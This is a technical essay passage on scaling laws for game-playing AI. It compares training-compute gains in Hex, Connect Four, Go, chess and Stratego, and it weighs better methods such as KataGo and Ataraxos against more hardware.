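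In self-play, however, Braun's system filled its batches with positions from many games, so it gave up no search quality. This method leaves batches partly empty when too few searches are active at once. In one experiment, a quarter of the moves received 600 visits and the others 150. Once the short searches had finished, about 128 of 512 games were still searching, and they filled an average of only 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Running four visits in parallel in each search raised this average to 268 and sped up the search by about 20%, but each search then had less information for its choices.

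## How playing strength grows with training compute

Even if parallel training works perfectly, so that ten times the hardware does ten times as much useful computation per hour, the gain in playing strength depends on how strength responds to training compute. Researchers describe this response with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to compute, network size or the amount of data. Fitting one takes many training runs of different sizes, which few organisations could afford for a program like AlphaGo Zero, so the measurements below come from small games.

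### Hex on boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The rules are the same on every board, so Jones could enlarge the problem without changing anything else.

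Jones trained about 200 networks of different widths and depths and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. On each board size, every snapshot played 1,024 games against every other, for a total of about 700 million games. The results gave each snapshot an Elo rating, but only relative to the others. To fix the scale, Jones matched the best snapshots against MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on these small boards. The snapshots did about as well as MoHex, so a rating of 0 means perfect play and weaker players have negative ratings.

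Jones's experiments took about 500 GPU-hours of training and 100 of testing on a consumer card, because the networks were tiny. A network with 500,000 weights could play perfectly on the 9 × 9 board using about 500,000 operations per position, while AlphaGo Zero's larger network needed roughly 66,000 times as many. The rules, the search and the network all ran on the GPU, with about 32,000 games in progress at once. Jones also used about 32,000 positions per update, a number chosen by measuring the gradient noise scale on the largest boards.

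Each training run followed an S-shaped curve. The program played at random for a while, then improved steadily, and finally levelled off at a height that depended on its network. For every amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot had reached with that much or less. These best ratings form the frontier, and a simple formula fits its rising part on all seven boards:

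rating = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · b − 4,400

C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the number of cells along one side of the board. The rating ranges from the level of random play, which is 570 − 270b in the fit, to a maximum of 0.

The first coefficient means that ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the board size. The second gives the cost of a larger board. One more cell per side lowers the rating by 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about 7 times the compute. The formula gives these values for four of the boards:

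| Board | Rating of random play | Compute to start improving | Compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | −240 | 5 × 10^10 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP |
| 5 × 5 | −780 | 2 × 10^11 FLOP | 7 × 10^12 FLOP |
| 7 × 7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10^11 FLOP | 3 × 10^14 FLOP |
| 9 × 9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10^12 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP |

Two figures in Jones's text don't match the fitted coefficients. Jones writes that the compute needed to rise above random play grows by a factor of 4 with each step up in board size, but the coefficients give about 2. He also writes that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo per step, but the coefficients give 270. The coefficients are more believable, because elsewhere in the paper he puts the distance on the 9 × 9 board at about 2,000 Elo. That is close to the 1,860 in the table, whereas steps of 500 from the smallest board would give more than 3,000.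 The compute needed for perfect play grows by a factor of 7 per step in both the text and the coefficients.

Jones then tested whether results on small boards predict results on larger ones, by fitting the formula to only the smallest boards and comparing its forecasts with the results on the rest. The forecasts were fairly accurate, and their error shrank quickly as Jones added each board size to the fit. Strength also rose smoothly, without a sudden jump that might mark the discovery of a key idea. Jones cautions that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple. The Elo ratings could also have been misleading if the programs beat each other in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. But a second set of ratings, based only on games against a single top program, showed a similar though noisier pattern.

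### What a straight line in Elo means

At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, doubling the compute adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150 points. A player 150 points ahead has an expected score of about 0.70 by the Elo formula.

Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it with a toy model suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the model, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player has a two-thirds chance of winning. One could imagine that each program searches a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, and that the program that finds the better strategy wins.

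In this model, a player with compute A beats one with compute B with probability A/(A + B), which matches the Elo formula if every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points. Jones measured a steeper gain of 500 points in Hex, and the difference is clearer at larger ratios of compute. With ten times the compute, a player wins 91% of games in the model, while a 500-point difference predicts 95%. In Hex, about 1.7 times the opponent's compute is enough to win two thirds of games. Jones treats the resemblance between the model and Hex as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

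The toy model also helps to explain what a straight line in Elo implies. Give each player a playing strength γ, such that

expected score of A against B = γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B)

This is the Elo formula again, with rating = 400 · log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises by k points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

γ ∝ C^(k/400)

A straight line in Elo therefore means that playing strength follows a power law. In the toy model the exponent is 1, so γ is the number of draws. For Hex the exponent is 500/400, or 1.25.

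Although γ grows quickly, each further gain in Elo takes more compute than the one before. On the 9 × 9 board, going from −1,000 to −500 takes about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP. The remaining 500 points to perfect play take about 1.5 × 10^16, ten times as much. On a machine running at a constant speed, Elo after t hours is rising at a rate of 500/(t · ln 10), or about 217/t, points per hour. That is 22 points per hour after ten hours and 2.2 after a hundred.

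A computer that is twice as fast as another reaches any given rating in half the time, so it saves more hours when the target rating is higher. If both start together, the faster one stays about 150 points ahead, whether they have trained for an hour or a month, until it reaches perfect play. A laboratory that wants to gain 150 points every month has to double its total training compute every month, through better hardware or increasingly long runs.

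All this holds on the frontier, where each amount of compute is used to train the network that plays best for that amount. As a single network approaches its own plateau, further training improves it less than the formula predicts.

### Choosing the network for Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) mainly examines how large the network should be. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place pieces on a 6 × 6 board, try to line up five, and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A Pentago position can offer up to 288 moves, compared with at most seven in Connect Four, but Connect Four games last longer, averaging about 25 moves compared with 17 in Pentago.

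Neumann and Gros used networks with layers between 4 and 256 units wide and trained each size six times from different random weights. The search used 300 visits per move in both training and matches. They first trained every network for 10,000 updates, long enough that further training made little difference and only the network's size limited its strength. Playing strength then grew as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, so a network ten times as large was about 350 Elo points stronger. In Connect Four, the trend ended only when programs came within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

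They next looked at the frontier for training compute, as Jones had done. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, much lower than in Hex. It was even lower in a third game, Oware, though training there ran into difficulties.

| Game | Exponent for compute | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 500 | 151 | 0.70 |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 120 | 0.67 |
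| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 0.59 |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 0.59 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 45 | 0.56 |

A gain of 500 points takes ten times the compute in Hex but would take nearly 190 times in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros don't know why. The games differ, and so do the networks. Jones varied both depth and width, while Neumann and Gros kept depth fixed. They also left most training settings at their software's defaults. Better settings might change the exponents, as happened with the first scaling laws for language models. The near-identical results for Connect Four and Pentago are therefore good evidence of a power law but weaker evidence that the exponent is 0.55.

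The two exponents together show how the best network size grows with compute. With size as the only limit, strength is proportional to N^0.88, where N is the number of weights. Along the frontier, it is proportional to C^0.55. If both describe the same programs, then N^0.88 grows in step with C^0.55, and

N_best ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

The first law strictly applies only to networks that have finished improving, and networks on the frontier would still improve with more training. But Neumann and Gros also recorded which network size was best at each amount of compute, and these sizes fit the predicted slope well.

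With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large. The cost of evaluating a position in a fully connected network is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so this leaves enough compute to evaluate about 2.4 times as many positions. Training the old network for longer, or training a huge network on only a few games, produces a weaker player than the same compute could.

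A program on the frontier is also still improving when its compute runs out. Neumann and Gros found that programs got considerably better if training continued past this point, but that a larger network would have used the extra compute more effectively. Training a network until it stops improving is therefore wasteful if the aim is the strongest program for a given amount of training compute.

After the same number of positions, the larger networks were always stronger than the smaller ones. When games are scarce, as with GT Sophy's consoles or a physical robot, it is therefore better to use a larger network than the compute frontier suggests, as long as it can respond in time. In a fast simulator, the choice depends on how much compute the larger network takes to run.

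### Were DeepMind's networks too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their line for the best network size to the training compute of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and found that both programs' networks were far smaller than the line predicts. If the line applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time with networks up to a hundred times as large. Neumann and Gros also point to the long, nearly flat ends of the published training curves as a sign that the networks were too small. Using the lower exponent from Oware, the networks are still smaller than predicted, but by much less.

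They caution that the line may not apply, since the games are much larger and the networks have a different design. The design could account for the whole gap. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had about 46 million weights in its main layers, but it applied each of them at all 361 points of the board, so it did about 720 operations per weight, compared with two in a fully connected network. A fully connected network that did the same arithmetic for each position would have about 16 billion weights. AlphaGo Zero looks too small for the line when measured by number of weights, but it may have been too large when measured by arithmetic per position. The small-game results don't show which measure should be extended to larger games.

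The flat ends of the curves are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute always looks almost flat at the end when plotted against days. From the day AlphaGo Zero drew level with AlphaGo Master to the end of its second run, its training compute rose by a factor of 1.9 and its rating by roughly 327 points. That is nearly 1,200 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than twice the slope for Hex. The calculation is rough because it relies on a reported date for when the two programs were level.

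DeepMind also had a reason to prefer smaller networks: in a fixed time, a player can examine fewer continuations with a larger network. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four by giving fully trained programs equal computation per move, so that the smallest could examine up to a hundred times as many continuations as the largest. Strength still rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend, and the shortfall began at smaller sizes when the programs had less computation per move.

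### When a larger network plays worse

Oware is a traditional African game in which players move seeds around a board of twelve pits and capture them. In the 2022 experiments, strength rose with network size up to a point and then dropped, even though a larger network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros first suspected the input, which consisted of seed counts instead of the zeros and ones they used for other games. On a toy problem with a similar fault, the large networks trained normally once a new network had to beat the current one before replacing it in self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero.

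In a later paper, Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same drop in checkers and proposed a different cause. They started from how often each position occurs during training. In Connect Four and Pentago, these frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts:

frequency of the nth most common position ∝ 1/n^α

The measured α is about 0.8 to 1.0, mostly because of how games branch. Suppose every position allows seven moves and the players choose at random. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after one move occurs in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in a forty-ninth. A position that is seven times as rare ranks about seven times lower, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the rank by frequency. Real rules and better play smooth out the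 steps in this curve but change its slope only a little.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of language models that connects such frequencies with scaling laws. It assumes that a network learns separate skills from most to least common, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger network can therefore learn more skills, but each additional skill is rarer and so improves performance less.

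The Connect Four programs partly behaved this way. Larger networks predicted the result more accurately overall, and predictions were most accurate for the most common positions. The accuracy on common positions is surprising because they come early in the game and are the hardest to judge. A solver needs vastly more time for them than for the rare positions near the end. However, accuracy did not drop suddenly at one point in the list, as the theory assumes it does. The theory's formula also produces a power law only when α is above 1, so it can't supply the exponents for these games. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no complete theory linking position frequencies to Elo.

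Researchers changed how often board positions occur by making programs choose their moves less randomly. The same games then recurred more often, and the frequencies fell off more steeply from common positions to rare ones. In Connect Four, the exponent for network size changed along with the frequencies, within a range where the quality of the moves stayed the same. At the least random settings, though, a small set of repeated games supplied 75–90% of the positions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

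Oware and checkers have an unusual set of common positions because many different games end in the same nearly empty boards. Both sides lose pieces until one has none left, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks. In Oware, almost none of the hundred or so most common positions come from late in the game, but further down the frequency ranking, the share of late positions quickly rises above 80%.

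Larger networks predicted the late positions better and the early ones worse. The largest Oware network initially improved on the early positions, then lost some of that ability while it continued to improve on the late ones. The loss matters more than the gain, because a search can work out a nearly empty board without the network's help, while the opening depends on the network's evaluations. Neumann and Gros suggest that networks forget early positions more easily because the correct values of those positions keep shifting as the players improve. The value of a late position hardly changes, since the game is already decided.

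The early losses are consistent with the drop in strength, but the experiments don't establish the cause. Removing the late turns from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware. The analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the training data. In checkers, the pattern is much harder to see. If the explanation is right, Go and chess should avoid this failure, because a Go game ends with many stones on the board in a huge number of possible arrangements, and a checkmate can occur while many pieces remain.

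### From small boards to 19 × 19 Go

If the Hex formula held on a 19 × 19 board, reaching perfect play would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 14 times the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's longer run. The forecast extends a trend measured over seven board sizes by another ten, so small errors in the growth factor compound. If compute grew by a factor of 6 per board size instead of 7, the forecast would be about 10^24 FLOP, and with a factor of 8 it would be nearly 2 × 10^25.

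Applying the result to Go is much less certain. The slope in the small games ranges from 148 to 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and we can't tell from the rules of Go whether its slope should fall in that range, or where. The estimate from AlphaGo Zero's last weeks of training lies far outside it. Go also has captures and much longer games, and its best programs use deep networks with a different structure.

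In small games, relatively few rating points separate random play from perfect play. The gap is less than 2,000 points in 9 × 9 Hex, whereas adding search to AlphaGo Zero's trained network raised its Go rating by more than that. Jones could measure Hex ratings against perfect play, but no program can provide that reference for 19 × 19 Go. If a Go curve flattens, the program could therefore be nearing perfect play, or its network could be too small.

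Results from small Go boards may not hold even for full-size Go. Braun briefly considered using 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 Go to tune settings for chess with less compute. The games were short, the first player had a large advantage, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner. Braun concluded that settings found there would probably not carry over to chess, although he reports only exploratory games. Small boards differ from 19 × 19 Go in the same ways.

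Researchers can use small games to train many networks on several board sizes and check whether results on the smaller boards predict results on the larger ones, before spending a large budget on a network of suitable size. Results from small games also give a reason to expect a roughly constant gain in playing strength for each doubling of compute, though the size of that gain has to be measured in the target game.

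### Buying strength with search during play

The ratings in the Hex formula all came from programs that searched 64 positions per move. Jones also tested snapshots for the 9 × 9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until the search was down to a single position.

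Jones was initially surprised that search during play could replace training so easily, since search seemed to need much less compute. The likely explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that may arise. However, trained weights remain useful in later games, while the result of a search does not.

Whether extra training reduces total computation therefore depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the training compute and P the total computation for all the moves the program will ever make. Training ten times as long adds 9T and cuts P by 14/15, so it reduces the total once P exceeds about 9.6T. A program that plays a single match should rely on search, while one that serves millions of players should receive more training.

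Braun measured the value of search at chess over a much wider range. His finished network played matches of 100 games against Stockfish at several fixed strengths. The ratings below come from the opponent closest to its own level:

| Visits per move | Elo | 95% interval | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 |
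| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 |

Search raised the rating by nearly 1,600 points without any change to the network, but each tenfold increase in visits added less than the one before, so the curve flattens, unlike the straight frontier for training compute in Hex. The exact gains depend somewhat on the opponent. At 1,000 visits, matches against a weaker version of Stockfish gave the 2,823 rating reported for the parallel-search matches, about 100 points lower. At 100,000 visits, the ratings from the two opponents were within 4 points of each other. With the weaker opponent at both levels, the last tenfold increase would have added 179 points instead of 137. The two deepest settings also ran several visits in parallel, which probably lowered their ratings only slightly at those depths.

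A much smaller network could match the full one by searching longer, but this took much more computation per move. Braun trained a network with about 470,000 weights, 13.4 times fewer than the full network, on stored positions from self-play. With 100,000 visits per move, it scored 73 points out of 100 against a version of Stockfish. With 1,000 visits, the full network had scored 67 against the same version. The smaller network therefore needed on the order of 100 times as many visits to reach a similar level, while the arithmetic per visit fell by a much smaller factor.

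### The plateau in the chess program's training

Near the end of its training, Braun's program seemed to have stopped improving. With 64 visits per move, three late snapshots had ratings of 2,331, 2,335 and 2,347. With 400 visits, their ratings were 2,710, 2,714 and 2,658. Braun then continued training for another 9.2 hours and tested the program 28 times. Its average rating was only 3 points higher in the second half of these tests than in the first.

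This is weak evidence of a plateau, because even steady progress along a scaling law would be hard to detect over such a short time. If the extra training began after 60 hours, the midpoints of the two halves would be at about 62 and 67 hours. Between them, the slope for Hex predicts a gain of 15 points, and the slope for Connect Four predicts 7. If each test consisted of 100 games, chance would produce an error of about 10 points in the difference. The 3-point difference that Braun measured is therefore compatible both with no progress and with continued progress at the Connect Four slope.

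Braun expects further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds. The program is still about 400 points below the top of the Stockfish scale he used, and he thinks closing this gap would take changes to the training: a much larger network, deeper searches during self-play, less reuse of positions, or a larger replay buffer. The scaling studies most directly support using a larger network, since the best network size grows with compute.

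Braun's one attempt to train a larger network was inconclusive. The network initially reproduced the smaller one's predictions and continued training from there. It caught up with the smaller network but didn't clearly overtake it in the time available. Braun suspects that starting from the old predictions may have kept the new network close to the old way of judging positions. Training the larger network from random weights would avoid this, but it would first use compute to relearn what the smaller network had learned.

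## Better methods against more hardware

The curves for Hex and Connect Four show what happens when compute grows and the training method stays the same. A better method moves the whole curve, so that a program needs less computation to reach any given rating. If the method saves the same proportion at every point, the straight line from the scaling studies becomes

rating = k · log₁₀(E × C) + constant

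Here C is the training compute, k is the gain in points per tenfold increase in C, and E is the efficiency of the method compared with an earlier one. Doubling E adds as many points as doubling C. Measuring E requires two programs of about equal strength that used different methods and known amounts of compute, and Go has such a pair.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Facebook trained the final network of ELF OpenGo, its reproduction of AlphaZero, for 13 to 14 days on 2,000 V100 GPUs, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, also learned only from self-play, starting from random moves. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. In three matches of 400 games, KataGo was 69 to 96 Elo points ahead, give or take about 36 points. It won with equal visits per move and with equal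 thinking time.

A ratio of GPU-years could partly reflect faster code, so Wu also estimated how many network evaluations each program used in self-play. Giving larger networks more weight, Wu again found a factor of about 50. The ELF OpenGo figure is rough because Wu reconstructed it from a sample of game lengths and the program's 1,600 visits per move. But the two estimates agree well enough to rule out faster code as the main explanation.

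Wu also compared KataGo with Leela Zero, a reproduction of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained over several years, and found that KataGo needed about a tenth of the computation. This comparison is messier. Leela Zero's final network had twice as many layers as KataGo's, which helped it in matches with equal visits. It had also learned partly from games by ELF OpenGo's networks, and Wu left out the computation behind them. But bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's training.

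KataGo took 19 days to train, compared with two weeks for ELF OpenGo. It was 50 times more efficient per unit of computation but had only about 1/74 as many GPUs. If KataGo's run could be divided perfectly among 2,000 GPUs, it would take about six hours. In practice, the network updates would probably limit the speed well before the run became that short, because KataGo made them one after another in small batches of 256 positions.

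### What each technique contributed

Wu measured the effect of each main technique by repeating roughly the first two days of training without it. The last column below shows how much more training the program then needed to reach the same rating.

| Technique | Uses knowledge of Go | Elo lost without it | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fast and full searches | No | 87 | 1.37× |
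| Forced visits, removed from the targets | No | 53 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | No | 176 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Yes | 161 | 1.55× |

Forced visits deal with a weakness in how AlphaZero explores. Before each search, AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search occasionally tries an unexpected move. But a good move can look bad on its first visit, and the search then drops it. KataGo guarantees every move it has tried at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's noisy probability and N is the number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four of 600 visits. Most of these moves are bad, so unless a move turned out well, KataGo subtracts its extra visits before storing the search result, which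 keeps the network from learning to imitate the exploration.

Global pooling changes the network itself. Each layer in AlphaGo Zero's network combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers for information to get from one corner to another. KataGo's network also calculates averages and maximums over the whole board at a few places in the network and feeds them back to every point. This matters in Go because ko, the rule against repeating a position, can make a fight in one corner depend on threats in another.

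The next two techniques give the network more to learn from each game. One trains it to predict the opponent's reply as well as the best move. The other trains it to predict who will own each point of the board at the end and the winning margin. A win or loss alone doesn't show the network which part of the board decided the game. When it also predicts ownership, the training error is largest where it misjudged the position.

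The last row covers facts that AlphaZero's network had to learn on its own. KataGo's input includes how many empty points adjoin a group, which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a long forced chase across the board), and which areas are permanently safe. Two small rules also shorten the end of the game.

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two that use knowledge of Go for 2.6, so the larger part of the measured saving could in principle carry over to other games. Ownership of points is specific to Go, but Wu draws from it the general lesson that when a result is made up of smaller events, predicting those events too is likely to help.

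That leaves a factor of about five and a half that the experiments don't explain. Wu thinks the techniques help more than the table shows, since the effect of several was still growing when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure. The settings also show two other savings in computation, which Wu didn't test separately. KataGo started with a network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as the final one, and moved to the full size only after seven and a half days. It also averaged about 225 visits per move at first and 400 later, compared with ELF OpenGo's 1,600.

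The same table gives a rough slope for 19 × 19 Go of 550 to 870 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, which is steeper than for Hex. The slope is each Elo loss divided by the base-10 logarithm of its factor. But the ratings come from an early stage of training and from games among versions of KataGo, and such games tend to exaggerate differences.

Braun's chess program reuses some of the general techniques: global pooling, forced visits that it removes from the training targets, and an extra prediction of the next move's search result. He kept them without measuring what each one contributed, so his program shows that they can be used in chess but not how much computation they save there.

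### KataGo's training since then

Volunteers took over KataGo's training in November 2020. By autumn 2026, according to KataGo's project page, about 1,500 people had contributed 106 million games, roughly 25 times as many as in Wu's original run. More computation has gone into the program, but the method has also kept changing.

In March 2026, the project published a strong network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on existing public games, using a new optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Because the games already existed, nearly all the extra computation went into learning from them. In August, the project began moving self-play to transformers, the type of network that language models use. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks, and by autumn its highest-rated network was a transformer. The developers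 suspect that training problems still limit the transformers, and they hope that fixing these problems will make them stronger.

An improvement in the network's design can help both in training and in play. During play, a faster network lets the program examine more continuations in the same time, and the project estimates that each doubling of speed is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points.

### Fast and full searches in Go

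KataGo mixes shallow and deep searches because the two things an AlphaZero network has to learn call for different kinds of search. To learn to predict results, the network needs many finished games, because each game supplies only one noisy result. Shallow searches are best for this, since they finish games quickly and the games needn't be excellent. To improve its move probabilities, the network needs deep searches. A shallow search rarely departs far from the network's own first choices, so imitating it teaches the network little.

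Any fixed number of visits is a compromise between these needs. KataGo instead makes a random choice before every move:

1. With a probability of 25%, it runs a full search of 600 visits, including the exploratory noise, and stores the position for training.
2. Otherwise, it runs a fast search of 100 visits without noise, plays the move, and stores nothing.
3. At the end of the game, every stored position receives the game's result as its second target.

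An average move then takes 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits. The same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as searching every move to 600 visits would, but two thirds as many stored positions. The network trains on many more independent results, and each stored position still comes with a deep search. After two days, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200 visits.

This mixture learned faster than every fixed limit Wu tried, from 100 to 600 visits. The run with 600 visits on every move produced so few games that the network initially overfitted to them, even though he let it train on older data.

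### Why the mixture failed in chess

Braun tried a similar scheme with 600 visits on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. An average move took 262.5 visits, and 42.9% of all visits went to fast searches, whose positions the program did not use as main training targets. Compared with a full search on every move, the same number of visits produced 2.3 times as many games but only 57% as many main training positions.

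In Go, the extra games are worth having fewer deeply searched positions. KataGo stored about 57 positions per game, and if these were a quarter of the moves, its games lasted roughly 230 moves. Chess games are shorter, so each takes less computation to finish even without this method. The result is also often clearer from the position, since one side may be a rook ahead. The chess network was already learning to predict results well enough, so more results were unnecessary, and having fewer deeply searched positions slowed its learning of which moves to play, which still needed to improve.

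The fast searches still had some use, since they chose moves, affected the results of games and helped the program select starting positions for new ones. But once they finished, they left the batches on the GPU partly empty, which wasted more time. Braun's settings were also somewhat less favourable than Wu's. His fast searches used 150 visits, and with 100 they would have made up a third of the work. He doesn't report a match between programs that differed only in whether they used the mixture, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. He went back to a full search for every recorded move.

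A factor such as the 1.37 in Wu's table is therefore specific to one game at one stage of training. It depends on how long the games are and which of the two predictions is limiting the network. Hardware speedups are more predictable, because a chip that evaluates positions twice as fast does so in any game that uses the same network.

### Ataraxos and the game of Stratego

A much larger reduction in computing power has since come in Stratego, a war game played on a ten-by-ten board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the enemy flag. The opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. For years the best human players remained stronger than any program, including DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022.

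In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) describe Ataraxos, the first program to clearly beat the best humans. They wrote a GPU simulator designed to run about 10 million moves per second. To save memory, it stores a compact history instead of a full description of every past position, and rebuilds positions when training requires them.

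Training took a week and 208 billion moves. At its intended speed, the simulator could make that many moves in about six hours, less than 4% of the week. As in Generals.io, once the simulator was fast, the network accounted for most of the computation. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both from the results of the same games.

The main innovation is in how the networks change from one round to the next. With hidden information, ordinary self-play tends to run in circles instead of improving steadily. Ataraxos counters this with regularisation, which here means a pull towards random play. In simplified form, each update looks for new move probabilities π that maximise

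expected advantage − α · D(π, ρ) − (1/η) · D(π, π_old)

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The reference strategy ρ picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it, while π_old is the current strategy. α sets how strongly training pulls the strategy towards ρ, and η sets how much a single update can change the strategy.

Suppose a player has two moves and one is worth 0.2 more than the other. If these values stayed fixed, then after repeated updates the player would settle at choosing the better move 60% of the time with α = 0.5 and 88% of the time with α = 0.1. A stronger pull (a larger α) keeps the player from committing to a move that only works until the opponent adjusts, but it also makes play worse than it could be.

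Sokota and colleagues therefore lower both settings together. Early in training, the pull is strong and the updates are large, so the program improves quickly without cycling through the same strategies. Later, both are small so that it can play precisely. They compare the randomness to an energy reserve. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost its ability to learn and often became easy to exploit. Reducing it too cautiously left the program's skill underdeveloped.

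Like the Generals.io agent, Ataraxos trained only on moves with large positive or negative advantages, which made each round about 2.5 times as fast. Unlike in Generals.io, this also clearly improved learning per game, and Sokota and colleagues don't yet know why. They made another useful change that required no extra computing power, declaring training games drawn after 100 moves without a fight, although the real limit was 200. The program became stronger, possibly because it wasted less time on uneventful games.

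The main training took one week on 16 H100 GPUs. Training a third network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces then took four days on four H100s. During a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to create possible boards, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and adjusts its choice based on the outcomes.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and try them again. Twenty games is a small number, but a score of 85%, counting draws as half a win, against a player of this level leaves little doubt about who was stronger. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

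### Splitting the saving in two

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes, 2–3 months | 16 H100s, 1 week, plus 4 H100s, 4 days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |

Sokota and colleagues put the main training run at about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost and 1/30 of its games. Cost is the number of games multiplied by the cost of each game, so

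500 ≈ 30 × 17

The factor of 30 comes from the method, because it is a gain in sample efficiency, which faster chips or code would not have changed. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for slightly more than half of the total 500-fold saving, since 30 is a little more than the square root of 500.

The other factor, a cost per game about 17 times lower, reflects several differences. The H100 is a newer chip than the TPUs that DeepNash used, the simulator was written for speed, and the networks differ in size. Method also contributed. Ataraxos trained on about 300 examples per game, compared with roughly 900 to 1,800 for DeepNash, partly because it discarded the uninformative ones. Hardware alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

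These numbers are uncertain because the length of DeepNash's training comes from one developer's memory and the cost depends on the 2025 prices of two different kinds of chip. The programs also never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The limited evidence suggests that DeepNash was much weaker. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, losing to most of the top-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer. If so, the comparison understates the saving, since DeepNash would have needed even more games to reach the same level, if it could reach it at all.

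With small changes, the approach also produced the strongest known programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, and it beat three top players at a shorter form of Stratego. For two-player Hanabi, it used about a hundredth as much computation as the previous best program. Success in other games makes it less likely that the Stratego result depended on some peculiarity of that game, as the mixed searches depended on the length of Go games.

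A test of the search used during play compared the effects of method and computation. With its normal settings, the search took 1.26 seconds per move on one H100 and was rated 2,218. A smaller search that took about a fifth of the time was rated 2,169, so the extra computation added roughly 50 points. Removing the term that kept the search close to the network's own choices left the time unchanged but lowered the rating to 1,733, below the 2,095 of the network with no search. Without the term, the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

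Ataraxos still benefited from more hardware. When Sokota and colleagues trained it without spreading the work across many GPUs, its rating rose in a similar pattern but stayed substantially lower.

### How much of the progress was hardware?

The longest records of progress point more strongly towards computing power. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings of chess and Go programs and the speeds of the computers they ran on, then fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of speed.

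| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the fit | 31 | 104 |
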